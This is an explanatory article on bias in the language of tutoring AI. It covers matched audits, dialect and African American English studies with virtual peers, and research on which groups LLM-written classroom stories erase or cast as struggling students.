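# Bias in tutoring AI: how its language can harm children from underserved communities

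## What is meant by bias in the language of a tutoring AI?

A tutoring AI is any AI system that uses language to teach a learner. This includes both programs that show a prewritten hint beside a sum and chatbots that can discuss a novel. Its language is biased when it addresses, describes or serves some groups of learners worse than others without a justification in their work or needs. The groups of most concern are those that schools or technology have already served worse, which researchers call underserved. They may be defined by race, gender, family income, home language or dialect. The concern predates current chatbots. In *Words of Wisdom*, Buddemeyer, Walker and Alikhani (2021) argued that AI language carries traces of the people behind it and that this could harm young learners.

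### The systems that children meet

The oldest kind of tutoring AI is the hint system, which sets problems and shows a hint when the child makes a mistake. In the classic versions, a person wrote every hint in advance, so all children who make the same mistake read the same words. With a reading tutor, the child reads aloud, speech recognition software turns the recording into text, and the program compares that text with the page and responds to any mismatch. Essay-feedback tools comment on drafts. Chatbots answer whatever the child types, and some, such as Khanmigo, are instructed to offer hints and questions instead of the answer.

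Other assistants write for the teacher. They draft worksheets, learning plans, reports and messages to parents, so a child may never type a word to them and still read, or live with, what comes out. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, add a further route into schools, through software that handles scheduling and other organisation. (K–12 is the American term for schooling from kindergarten to the end of high school.)

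US students now commonly use AI for schoolwork, but few use purpose-built tutors. eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND found the share of students from middle school to college who use AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2026 and found that 70% used AI for schoolwork. Of those users, 68% used general tools such as ChatGPT, 41% used reading or writing assistants, and only 14% used tutors such as Khanmigo.

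Underserved children seem to use AI for schoolwork more than other children do, so they are regularly exposed to any bias it has. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found that 55% of Latino and 53% of Black AI users got help with schoolwork from it at least weekly, compared with 44% of White users. Children who struggle to stay focused on assignments also used it more often than those who do not.

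Ipsos' *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students' critical thinking* (2026), a poll of 545 teachers, found that 62% had used AI in their work. Of these users, 69% had made classroom materials with it and 41% had written reports or messages to parents. Far fewer teachers use it during lessons, with 23% doing so at least one day a week.

### How a reply comes about

Most current tutoring AI runs on a large language model (LLM), which developers first train on large amounts of text to continue text and then tune to answer people. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies, explains that the training text includes textbooks, essays and online forums. Given some text, the model computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of one. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness,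 adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Because of this randomness, the same question can get two different answers.

What the model learned in training is the same for every child, so anything that fits a reply to a particular child must be in the text before the reply. The product may insert fields from a student profile, such as grade level or test scores, or a teacher may type a description into the prompt. The child's own words can also reveal information about the child.

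An identity cue is anything in the text given to a model that indicates who a student may be. "The student is Black" is an explicit cue. A name, a dialect or a passing detail can be an implicit one. A child who writes "he be late on Mondays" may be using African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans, and unintentionally gives a cue. Any of these cues can shift the probabilities of the words that follow, even if no programmer has written a rule about race or gender. Delikoura and colleagues cite research in which prompts with male-associated names received more confident or positive assessments than equivalent prompts with female-associated names.

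### Three kinds of harm

The terms for these harms come from research on algorithms in general. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, describes five types of harm. The three that already had well-settled definitions in the field fit the classroom best.

Representational harm happens when a system demeans a group, leaves it out, or treats another group's ways as the norm. Suppose a worksheet generator produces a year of word problems in which every engineer is a man and every cleaner has a Spanish surname. These problems cause representational harm even though every child in the class gets the same worksheets and none is treated differently.

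Allocative harm happens when a system gives a group less of something of value, such as marks, places or demanding teaching. A teacher might ask an assistant for reading plans for two pupils with the same test scores, mention that one lives in public housing, and get an easier book list for that pupil.

Quality-of-service harm happens when a system works less well for one group than for another, as when a reading tutor keeps mistaking a Mexican American girl's correct reading for errors. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* counts alienation and extra labour as part of this harm, along with the lost benefit. The girl is alienated by a device that fails because of who she is, and she has to repeat herself or change how she talks before the software will let her move on.

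One category of harm can lead to another. If the reading tutor keeps the girl at a lower level because of errors it wrongly marked, she also misses out on demanding teaching. If it then corrects her accent, it treats someone else's accent as the norm. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes more generally how gaps in performance can lead to both of the other harms.

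### Bias and adaptation

A good tutor adapts to each child, and much of the appeal of tutoring AI is that it can do the same. According to Ipsos (2026), 40% of teachers who use AI create custom learning plans with it for students at different skill levels. Teenagers also adapt the tools themselves. In the Common Sense Media survey, 44% of those with a formal plan for a disability or learning need had adjusted an AI tool to suit how they learn, compared with 34% of those without one. So a difference between two replies is not by itself evidence of bias. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a paper on testing language models, allows for such differences by defining fair performance as "equal, or justifiably different, across groups". This definition leaves open the hard question of what counts as a justification.

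The most useful test for bias in tutoring is whether a difference in the tutor's language comes from the student's work or from a label. If a boy misreads three fraction problems in a row, a tutor that simplifies its wording is responding to something he did, and it can stop as soon as he copes. A tutor that simplifies its wording because a boy's profile lists him as poor is responding to a label that contains nothing about what he understands and that he can't remove by doing good work.

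There is a serious objection to this. Group averages do differ on many school tests, so a label carries some information, and ignoring information makes predictions worse. Test theory even has a standard formula for using it:

estimated ability = r × score + (1 − r) × group average

Here r is the reliability of the test, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). Say two children both score 60 on a test with a reliability of 0.8, and their groups average 70 and 50. The formula puts the first child at 62 and the second at 58. If the inputs are right, those estimates will be closer on average to the children's true scores than the raw scores are.

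But they also rate identical work differently, which disadvantages children who have outperformed their group's average. The case for using the label is even weaker for a tutor, because it can ask more questions. As the answers accumulate, r rises towards 1 and the label drops out of the formula. A tutor that acts on the label early may never collect those answers, because a child who gets only easy questions cannot show that they could answer harder ones. An LLM's associations also come from whatever people wrote, not from this formula, and are not guaranteed to match any real average.

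Some labels are relevant to teaching. English language learner (ELL) is a US school designation for students still learning English, and such a student may need unfamiliar words explained. But the designation is not a reason to give the student easier mathematics. It also covers both a child who arrived last month and one who is nearly fluent, so the child's own writing is a better guide than the label to which words need explaining.

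### The matched audit

Most of the evidence on bias in tutoring AI comes from matched audits, in which researchers give a model the same task many times, change only the identity cue, and compare the outputs.

Suppose an auditor sends a model this prompt: "A fifth-grader from a high-income family added 1/3 and 1/4 and got 2/7. Write a reply to the student." The model replies, "Not quite. Are thirds and fourths the same size? What could you cut both of them into?" She then changes "high-income" to "low-income" and sends the prompt again. This time it replies, "Great effort! The answer is 7/12. Just turn both into twelfths and add."

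Both replies are friendly and mathematically correct, and a teacher who saw only one of them would have no complaint. Comparing them shows that one child was given a problem to think about, while the other was given praise and a finished answer.

A single pair proves very little, though, because replies vary by chance. The auditor might get the same contrast from sending one prompt twice. So she runs each version a few hundred times and scores every reply by a fixed rule, such as whether it gives the answer away. Ideally, the scorer does not know which prompt a reply came from.

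Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* describes Common Sense Media's audit of two assistants for teachers, MagicSchool and Google's Gemini. The researchers submitted one description of a struggling student 50 times with names common among white Americans and 50 times with names common among Black Americans. The differences emerged only when the plans were compared, and the plans for Black-coded names did not all look negative on their own. A teacher who asks for one plan for one child therefore cannot spot the bias. Both companies told Chalkbeat that they could not reproduce the result. The original gap may have been chance, the companies may have changed their models in the meantime, or they may have tested in a different way. Chalkbeat's account does not settle which, and it gives examples of the wording but no figure for the size of the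 gap.

How an audit signals a student's race also matters. An explicit label is unambiguous, but few teachers would type "this student is Black" into a request for feedback. Names are more realistic, but a first name can suggest class, age or religion as well as race, so the auditor cannot be sure which of these affected the model's feedback.

When a well-run audit finds a gap in output, the cue caused it, because nothing else differed. This does not show that any child learned less. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a system does in producing certain words from the effect of those words in the world. An audit observes only the words. Its students are usually invented, and a real product might never pass the cue to the model. Measuring the effect on learning requires an experiment with children, and *The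 Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found no high-quality causal study of students in US schools among more than 800 papers.

A tutoring system can be biased even if an audit finds no gap in how it treats different groups of children. A worksheet generator that portrays engineers as men would pass such an audit because it gives every child the same page.

### Statistical significance and effect size

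Suppose the auditor runs each prompt 200 times, and the model gives the answer away in 30% of replies about the high-income student and 45% of replies about the low-income student. The auditor then has to judge separately whether the difference could be due to chance and whether it is large enough to matter.

A test of statistical significance estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. If income had no effect on the model's responses, a gap of 15 points or more would turn up in roughly one such audit in 500. Researchers usually call a result significant when that probability is below one in 20, so this gap is significant. With only 20 runs of each prompt, the same gap would turn up by chance about one time in three, and the auditor could conclude nothing from it. At the one-in-20 threshold, an audit that makes 100 comparisons across several models, groups and measures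 should also expect about five "significant" gaps even if no bias exists.

Effect size measures how big the gap is. With 20,000 runs of each prompt, a difference between 30% and 31% would be statistically significant but too small for most people to care about. For yes-or-no outcomes, the gap in percentage points is enough. For outcomes on a scale, such as the reading level of a reply, researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual replies typically vary. If replies to one group average a reading level of grade 6.0, replies to the other average 5.5, and the standard deviation is 1.0, then d is 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Even at 0.5 the groups overlap a great deal, with about 31% of the replies to the better-served group falling below the other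 group's average.

An effect size of d = 0.5 means different things in an audit and in a trial with children. The standard deviation in an audit describes how much a model's replies vary, while in a trial of learning it describes how much children's scores vary. In a trial, a d of 0.5 would be a large effect by the standards of education research, but a d of 0.5 in the wording of feedback cannot be converted into any amount of learning lost.

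## Does a tutoring AI's own way of speaking carry an identity?

A tutor that speaks to every child in exactly the same way would pass a matched audit. Buddemeyer and colleagues argued that it could still do harm, because no way of speaking belongs to everyone. Their argument has five steps:

1. All language gives clues about who produced it, such as their race, gender, age and social class.
2. The language of an AI comes from people. Either someone wrote it, or a model generated it after training on text that people wrote.
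3. A child who reads or hears that language may attribute the clues to the AI.
4. Language that developers consider neutral may be the language of the dominant group.
5. Children outside that group may then learn, without anyone saying so, that their own way of speaking is abnormal.

This is a hypothesis based on earlier research in linguistics and education. The paper proposing it had no results of its own yet, so each step needs checking.

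### What people hear in language

Linguists say that language "indexes" identity, meaning it points to an identity without stating it. Someone who says "he running" where standard English has "he is running" is using a feature of African American English (AAE), and many American listeners will guess that the speaker is Black. The guess can be wrong, because people of other backgrounds use AAE too. *Modeling Culturally Authentic Style Shifting with Virtual Peers* (Cassell, Geraghty and colleagues, 2009) points out that some African Americans use AAE everywhere, some use only a few of its features, and some use it only in certain company.

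The claim that "all language" carries an identity is also too strong for a tutor's shortest remarks. "Check your subtraction in the second line" could come from almost anyone. A story or a long conversation gives a reader far more evidence of the speaker's identity.

AI language clearly comes from people when someone writes the hints by hand. An LLM blends the writing of many people, so the clues to identity in its language may not fit any one person. Buddemeyer and colleagues accept this and worry that an inconsistent identity could confuse users. The people who wrote most of the text still influence the blend most. The researchers note that much of the training data for language generators at the time came from crowdsourcing sites, which pay people for small online tasks, and that Black people and people over 40 are underrepresented on those sites. Today's LLMs learn mostly from other kinds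 of text, so that gap is weak evidence about them.

People respond to machines socially. *Will AI shape the way we speak?* (2025) describes research in which people adjusted the rhythm and melody of their speech to match a machine's. How much they adjusted varied with how polite and human the machine seemed. But people can treat a machine as a social partner without assigning it a race or a gender.

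Cassell's group came closer to testing that. They drew a virtual child called Alex and revised the drawing until children disagreed about Alex's race and gender. According to The Hechinger Report, which interviewed Cassell, Black students said Alex was Black, White students said Alex was White, and both boys and girls said Alex was their own gender. So children do give a machine an identity, but they may give it their own when the cues are ambiguous. This complicates the argument, since a child might hear a plain-spoken tutor as one of their own group.

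### Is standard English neutral?

Buddemeyer and colleagues cite earlier findings that members of minorities often associate "standard" speech with the dominant group, even though members of that group hear nothing racial in it. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, collected ratings that test this on AI text. They took standard English interviews from National Public Radio, an American broadcaster, and cut off each answer partway. Black American adults then read an ending without knowing whether it was the speaker's own or written by an LLM. They rated their agreement with several statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

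| Who produced the ending | Sounds like something a White American would say | Sounds like something a Black American would say |
|---|---|---|
| The real speaker | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 | 1.02 | 0.31 |
| Mixtral | 0.81 | 0.11 |

The raters heard standard English as White, whether a person or a model had produced it. They still thought a Black American could talk like this, since the averages in the last column are all slightly above zero. The statements mentioned race, so raters may have noticed it more than they would have unprompted, and they were judging radio interviews rather than tutoring. Even so, this is good evidence that text a developer would call neutral does not sound neutral to everyone.

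It is much harder to show that children conclude their own speech is abnormal. Cassell and colleagues recorded 20 African American third-graders, aged 8 to 10, working in pairs. Each pair built a Lego bridge, then practised explaining it to a teacher, taking turns to play teacher and student. Fourteen of the children used less African American English (AAE) in the pretend classroom than while building. Their average fell from about 10 AAE features per 100 words to about 3, although their teachers had described them as speaking only AAE. No adult was in the room during the building, and each child had the same partner throughout, so the change came from the situation.

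These children had already connected school with standard English, so the effect of a tutor that spoke only standard English would be hard to isolate. A child can also think "this is how people talk at school" without thinking that anything is wrong with how people talk at home. Neither Cassell and colleagues nor Buddemeyer and colleagues measured whether children thought something was wrong with how people talk at home.

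### The study of questions about pictures

Buddemeyer and colleagues designed a study of what identity people hear in AI language. It used visual question generation, in which a model writes a question about a picture. A storybook app might do this to get a child talking. For a photo of a peach with a face drawn on it, their sample questions were "Who drew a face on that peach?" and "Is it rude to draw on peaches?" The second arguably reveals more about the person asking, because it brings in an idea of good manners.

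The researchers planned to train four models. One would learn from an existing collection of questions, and the other three would each learn mainly from questions written by one group: Black people, women, or people aged 40 and over. Paid participants in the United States would each write two questions for five to eight pictures from a set of 500. The researchers chose these groups partly because they could recruit enough people from them. They also wanted questions from non-binary people, but fewer than 2,000 workers on the recruitment site gave a gender other than male or female, and the study's other requirements would have reduced that number further.

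The target was at least 150 people per group. When the paper came out, the authors had 101 people in total, of whom 53 were Black, 51 were women and 70 were aged 40 or over. Many belonged to more than one group. The authors had decided not to analyse any questions until the set was complete, so the paper contains no results.

The interviews had not yet taken place either. People from the same three groups would look at pictures with questions from the different models and describe who they imagined was asking. The interviewer would then tell them whose questions had trained each model, and ask what seemed helpful or harmful and how they would design such a system.

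This was a fair test, because guesses unrelated to the groups behind the models would have been a reason to doubt that short questions carry much identity. The results do not appear to have been published since.

### Virtual peers that speak African American English

Researchers can also test whether a tutor's voice matters by changing it and seeing what children do. Most of this work with AAE-speaking children comes from Cassell's group, which used virtual peers: animated children who work on a task alongside a real child. One of these peers, Alex, appeared on a large screen across the table from the child. In the early versions, Alex spoke AAE while building with the child and standard English when they practised presenting. Speech software for AAE did not exist then, so a person behind the scenes helped run Alex's side of the conversation.

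Finkelstein, Ogan and colleagues (2013) report in *Alex* that when the machine, Alex, switched to standard English for the presentation, the children did too, and they moved further towards it than they did with human partners. So a machine's way of speaking can influence a child's, at least within a session.

The group then ran a simpler experiment on whether dialect affects how well children reason about science. The children were third-graders who spoke AAE. The researchers showed each of them a picture of a character called Jamie and said that a pupil on the other side of Pittsburgh had chosen it. The child recorded a greeting and a science explanation, listened to Jamie's recording, and then recorded another explanation. Jamie's science content was the same for everyone, but there were three versions of the recording:

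- AAE throughout
- standard English throughout
- AAE for the greeting and standard English for the science

The researchers scored how well the children reasoned, such as whether they proposed hypotheses and supported them with evidence. Children who heard AAE throughout did best. *Investigating the Impact of Designing and Implementing Culturally Aligned Technological Systems* (Finkelstein, 2015) reports an average improvement of two standard deviations.

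That effect is four times the size of one that would already count as large in education research, and it probably overstates lasting learning. The children had a single session, and the researchers scored a recording made right after an example of what they were scoring. Finkelstein's summary doesn't give the number of children or a margin of error, and it is unclear whether the two standard deviations are measured against the children's own first recordings or against the children who heard standard English. The direction of the result is more believable than its size. Jamie's voice was a recording of a real child, so the experiment tested dialect and not an AI's imitation of it.

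Justine Cassell's *Scaffolding Science Achievement in a Culturally Diverse Classroom* says it is still unclear why AAE would help, but gives two possible explanations. Children may find it easier to process information in the dialect they speak at home, or they may feel more rapport with a partner who talks like them.

In the third version of the recording, Jamie gave the children a friendly greeting in AAE and then switched to standard English. If rapport alone explained the benefit of AAE, these children should have done about as well as those who heard AAE throughout. They did not, which hints that AAE made the science easier to follow. But the switch itself may have weakened that rapport.

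The children's speech also fits the idea that speaking standard English took extra effort. In the interview, Cassell said that children who had heard only standard English spoke slowly and laboriously, and suggested that this effort left them less capacity for the science. But children also speak slowly when they are nervous or copying a careful speaker.

According to the group's final project report, on the grants database Grantome, a partner who uses more standard English leads children to use more of it too, but an example in AAE is more likely to lead to good science talk. A designer therefore has to decide whether a given lesson should prioritize standard English or science talk.

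### Other attempts to match the tutor to the learner

Finkelstein lists several earlier systems that drew on their learners' culture. One explained mathematics word problems through rap lyrics with AAE features. Another, *Trinbago Adventures*, let Caribbean students choose how much dialect they heard. She writes that each had some success with its intended learners. But these systems changed the music, the games or the cultural references along with the dialect, so it is unclear how much the dialect contributed. She also describes an experiment in which German adults liked a virtual character better when it spoke a regional dialect, but this does not show that people learn more from a tutor that speaks one.

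In an older study that Cassell recalled in the Hechinger interview, students could choose a mathematics tutor from a set of Black and White men and women. They preferred a tutor of their own gender and ethnicity, but they learned the most from the White man. The Black male tutor wore gold chains, a backwards baseball cap and trousers around his knees. The designers had changed the tutor's race and added an insulting stereotype at the same time, so the result is very weak evidence about whether a respectful match would work.

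Whether the tutor writes or speaks seems to matter too. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) built chatbots that used African American English (AAE) and had AAE speakers compare them with standard English ones. The written AAE chatbots often did worse, while the spoken ones benefited from an African American voice. One possible reason is that people mostly speak AAE and seldom see it written, so a typed version may look like a caricature. Jamie spoke with a real child's voice, so a good result with Jamie is a poor guide to how a typed chatbot would do.

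### When do people want an AI to use AAE?

Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black American adults how they would want a system to speak in seven situations, including an online course taught by an avatar. For each situation, participants could choose standard English always, AAE always, automatic matching to the user's own language, a manual switch, or no preference as long as the system worked.

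Most answers favoured either standard English or the switch. Support for standard English was stronger in formal settings such as email, and people were more willing to accept automatic matching in text messages. On the whole, they wanted AAE to be available and to decide for themselves when to use it.

That is hard to apply to an eight-year-old, because all 104 participants were adults and 81 of them had been to college. A switch in a children's tutor also raises the question of who controls it, since a child, a parent and a teacher could each want a different setting.

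### Imitation that mocks

The case for matching assumes that the AI can speak the dialect well. Sandoval and colleagues tested this by having LLMs complete transcribed interviews with Black Americans and posts from Twitter (now X), again with Black American raters. On average, raters did not find the models' AAE mocking or offensive, but they did find that it contained more features of AAE than the original text. On this measure, they gave the real interview answers 0.18 and GPT-4o mini's endings 1.18.

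The one clear failure was Llama 3's completions of the Twitter posts, which raters leaned slightly towards calling mocking, with an average of 0.14, compared with −0.79 for the original posts. Individual completions can also be much worse than the average. In one interview about growing up around drugs, Mixtral had the speaker say it was "real hard fo' me tuh concentrate, ya feel me?", and a rater agreed as strongly as the scale allowed that this sounded like someone making fun of Black speech.

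A tutor produces a lot of text, so rare failures add up. If 25 children each get 20 replies a day and one reply in 100 reads as mockery, the class sees five such replies a day.

The models also needed examples of real AAE in the prompt to imitate it well. Without them, they refused, ignored the instruction or went off topic. A developer who just adds "speak African American English" to a tutor's instructions will probably get worse results. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well imitate AAE better, but a family may still object to a company's software performing their dialect, however accurately it does so. Buddemeyer and colleagues warn of "linguistic minstrelsy", a term that recalls the stage shows in which White performers caricatured Black people.

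### Variety within a group

Matching a tutoring AI's way of speaking to its users also requires deciding what to match. Buddemeyer and colleagues give the example of Parent-EMBRACE, a reading app for Latino children aged 5 to 10 and their parents. Even within this audience, no single voice would suit every family, because they may have roots in Mexico, Puerto Rico, the Dominican Republic or several places at once, and some come from the countryside and others from cities.

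Use of AAE also varies widely from child to child. Among the 20 children that Cassell and colleagues recorded, it ranged from about 1 to 39 features per 100 words. A tutor that spoke AAE to every child whose profile listed them as Black would be responding to that label rather than to anything the child had said.

Responding to the child's own speech would be better, but the software then has to recognise the dialect. Finkelstein and colleagues built a detector that used features such as pitch and loudness, and it classified 71.4% of test sentences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. All the sentences came from one professional actor, which is a much easier test than a noisy classroom. Current speech technology should do better. A more basic problem is that the detector classified every sentence as one of two dialects, while many children mix them. A child may also use AAE with friends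 and not want to hear it from a tutor.

### Communities that disagree

After the Jamie experiment, Finkelstein and her colleagues interviewed teachers, who said they would be very uncomfortable using such a system with their students, however much it helped them learn. Finkelstein attributes this kind of reluctance to misconceptions about dialect, a lack of training, and fear of causing offence and losing their jobs. Cassell told The Hechinger Report that schools had refused her access once she explained her research.

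Black teachers and families disagree about whether children should speak the vernacular. Cassell said that some of her friends' parents threatened to beat them for speaking it at home, while other friends' grandmothers scolded them for not speaking it when they came home from school. One Black teacher told her that a child who said "I be walking" would be walking to the principal's office. After long conversations with Cassell, the teacher stopped telling children to "speak right" and began asking them for their "school English".

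Not all of this opposition comes from prejudice. Standardised tests and many employers use standard English, so parents have a good reason to want a tutor that gives their child practice in it. Cassell's group shares that aim, since Alex was partly meant to help children learn to switch between dialects. Buddemeyer and colleagues wrote that "communities do not speak with a single voice" and expected their interviewees to propose contradictory remedies.

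A tutor could avoid much of the dispute by understanding AAE without speaking it. It would accept "he running" as a good answer and reply in standard English, so it wouldn't risk imitating AAE badly or need to guess the child's race. But if the Jamie result holds up, this compromise has a drawback, because the children who heard the science in standard English reasoned less well about it.

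## Who appears in the stories and examples that AI writes for learners?

Tutoring AI also writes stories and examples about people. If a teacher asks for a story in which one pupil helps another with science, the model invents both pupils, and the names it chooses can suggest which groups are good at science and which need help. A matched audit would miss this, so researchers leave identity out of the request, collect thousands of stories and count who appears in which role.

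*Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) examines who appears in 500,000 short stories collected between August and November 2023 from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Some prompts were about work or relationships. The classroom prompts came in pairs, one for each of 15 school subjects. In the science pair, one prompt was for a story about "an American student who excels in science class", and the other was for a story about "an American star student who mentors a struggling student in science class". Each model answered every prompt 1,000 times, which produced 75,000 stories about a student who excels and 75,000 about a star and a struggling student.

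The researchers inferred gender from pronouns, titles and words such as "sister". For race they used first names, because about 91% of the stories gave only a first name. They looked up each name in the records of 27 million Florida voters, who had stated their own race. About 72% of the voters called Maria were Latino, so each Maria in a story counted as 0.72 of a Latino character, and the remaining 0.28 counted toward other groups. The voter records have no separate category for Middle Eastern or Pacific Islander people, so the researchers used the names of people on Wikipedia to make estimates for those groups.

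### Erasure

Erasure, which the papers also call omission, means that a group appears less often than its share of the population would predict. The measure is a representation ratio:

representation ratio = group's share of characters ÷ group's share of the US population

A ratio of 1 means a group appears as often as expected from census data. In the stories about students who excel, White characters had a median ratio of about 1.25 across the five models. Across all three kinds of story, the medians for the other racial groups ranged from 0.22 to 0.66.

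Native American names almost never appeared. The term "Native American" appeared 109 times in the stories, 68 of them only as a historical topic that a class was studying. Faye-Marie Vassel, one of the researchers, said in Stanford HAI's *How Harmful Are AI’s Biases on Diverse Student Populations?* (2024) that when a Native American appeared as a successful learner, the model used phrases like "against all odds", as if the success were a surprise.

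These ratios depend strongly on the comparison population. The Florida voters were 63.9% White and the census population 59.3%, so a model that drew names at random from the voter records would have a ratio of 1.08 for White characters without favouring anyone. That explains some of the amount by which the stories' ratio of 1.25 exceeds 1, but not most of it. American schoolchildren are less White than the whole population. If half of them were White, the same stories would have a ratio of about 1.5.

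Another problem is that the first prompt asks for a student who excels. A low count for Latino students could mean that the models seldom write about them at all, or only that they seldom write about them as high achievers. The stories about two students help distinguish between these explanations.

### Subordination

For the stories about two students, the researchers compared the roles:

subordination ratio = group's share of struggling students ÷ group's share of star students

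Suppose a model writes 100 of these stories, and 20 of the struggling students but only four of the stars have Latino names. The ratio is 20% ÷ 4% = 5, so Latino names are five times as common among the struggling students as among the stars. If 60 of the struggling students and 90 of the stars have White names, their ratio is 0.67, even though most of the struggling students are White. The ratio measures which role a group tends to get, regardless of how often the group appears. It is also more robust than the representation ratio because it doesn't depend on census figures.

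These are the real counts for some common names in the classroom stories, with all five models combined:

| Name | Student who excels | Star who mentors | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Priya | 0 | 52 | 21 |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

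The models wrote about Latino students, but mostly as students who needed help. Characters named Maria were the struggling student 37 times as often as they were the star student.

This pattern has exceptions. Girls were generally more likely to be stars than to struggle, even in mathematics, and White girls had a median ratio of 0.25. The ratio was 0.45 for Asian girls but 7.70 for Asian boys. Amari, a mostly Black name, and Priya, a mostly Asian one, appeared as stars only in PaLM 2's stories. Models also reuse the same names often, so 1,251 Amaris are weaker evidence of how PaLM 2 portrays Black students than 1,251 different names would be. PaLM 2 tended to give other Black names the struggling role.

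The study's most striking figures need some caution. Its latest version, *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, calculates the ratio repeatedly, each time keeping only names more strongly associated with one race, and takes the median. By this measure, Claude 2.0 was 1,308.6 times as likely to make a Latino boy the struggling student as the star. Ratios get this large when the number of stars is close to zero. Shieh and colleagues report that Claude 2.0 made Juan the struggling student 1,380 times and the star once. If it had made him the star two more times, that ratio would have fallen from 1,380 to 460. It is safe to conclude that Claude 2.0 almost never made Juan the star, but the exact ratio means little.

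### Stereotyping

Because no ratio measures stereotyping, the researchers read a sample of stories with the most common names, defined the stereotypes they found, and checked whether different readers applied the definitions consistently.

In one Claude 2.0 story, John is the star of his Spanish class. He tutors Maria, who recently moved from Mexico and has trouble reading and writing Spanish, although it is her first language. The researchers saw two stereotypes in stories like this. The "perpetual foreigner" is a Latino, Asian or Middle Eastern character who has difficulties because they come from somewhere else. The "white savior" is a White character who gets the credit for another person's success. A single story could be harmless, since a child who speaks Spanish at home may well need help with writing it. The pattern is more worrying when, across thousands of stories, characters like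 Maria are usually the ones being helped.

The prompt may have caused some of this, because it calls the star "American" and leaves the struggling student's nationality open. A model could easily create a contrast by making the struggling student an immigrant, which might explain some of the Marias and Ahmeds. It is a poor explanation for Jamal, whose name suggests a Black American.

The team's companion paper, *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (2024), looks only at the classroom stories and relates them to psychological research on how stereotypes affect students. It uses the most egregious stories, chosen to show the range of possible harm, so its examples don't show how common such stories are. Neither paper tested the stories on children. The first version of the main study described the stereotypes as "known to trigger psychological harms", while the latest version mostly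 refers to potential harm and acknowledges that the team did not examine people's exposure to the text.

### Do newer models write different stories?

All five models are long out of date, and good results on standard bias tests don't show that their successors write fairer stories. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) note that recent models score near the maximum on the best-known tests, in which a model mostly has to recognise a stereotype or complete a set sentence. They had models write open-ended stories instead, and 247 people judged how harmful the associations in the stories were. Every model produced some harmful associations, which usually varied with the language of the prompt.

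The best recent evidence is about gender. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories, using matched prompts for a daughter or a son and varying the storyteller and the family's country of origin. Across the 62,873 stories they analysed, those for sons had 8.5% more words about agency (acting and achieving) and 6.7% fewer about communion (warmth and care for others). The balance between the two shifted in the same direction in all 15 models that produced enough usable stories, although in one the shift was too small to be sure of.

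In a 200-word story, each of these gaps comes to less than one word. No parent would notice such a small difference in one evening, and it is far smaller than the gap between Maria and Sarah. The researchers also counted words about every character, so a brave dragon raised the agency score as much as a brave child. When three people compared 50 pairs of stories, their judgements matched the word counts better for some qualities than for others. The study can't show whether girls hear about fewer careers, because career words appeared only 320 times in the whole collection.

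A request that doesn't mention a child's gender can produce a much larger gap. Parents and teachers can already generate illustrated stories with Google's Gemini Storybook (UW News, *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories*, 2026), and many children's stories are about animals. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to continue a story in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere, such as a river or a farm, and checked which pronouns the models used for the animal. In an earlier survey, 1,327 people had completed nearly the same story.

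| Who continued the story | Female animal | Male animal | No gender given |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.4% | 39.9% | 46.7% |
| Six LLMs | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |

The models wrote about male animals as often as people did, but they wrote about more animals without a gender and correspondingly fewer female ones. When an animal had a gender, people made it female about one time in four, and the models about one time in 20. The people were readers of The Pudding, a data journalism site, and may not be typical storytellers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

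Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models to avoid gendering characters in order to reduce bias. They infer this from the models' output and have no direct evidence of how the companies trained them. If they are right, the attempt at neutrality may have hidden the old preference for male characters without removing it. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.1, the newer of the two OpenAI models tested, made 65.2% of its animals male, the highest share of the six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share of female animals, at only 3.8%.

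AI-written stories can also over-correct. Finkley and colleagues cite research by Spillner in which ChatGPT's stories over-represented women in some traditionally male occupations and some traditionally female ones. A teacher might welcome a story about a female engineer even if most real engineers are men. Whether this counts as a bias depends on whether stories should match the world as it is or show children a wider range of possibilities.

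Recent evidence on race is thinner. *Insidious by Design* (2026) examines stories that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok wrote about characters with South African names. It concludes that the models portrayed Black characters sympathetically but "defined by what they must overcome", while White characters had goals to pursue. McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, describe 112 story prompts given to those three chatbots and Copilot. The resulting stories gave men plans and ambitions, while women were shown as emotional or caring for others. The two accounts may describe the same stories, so it is safer to treat them as one piece of evidence, and with only 112 prompts, chance could have affected the results.

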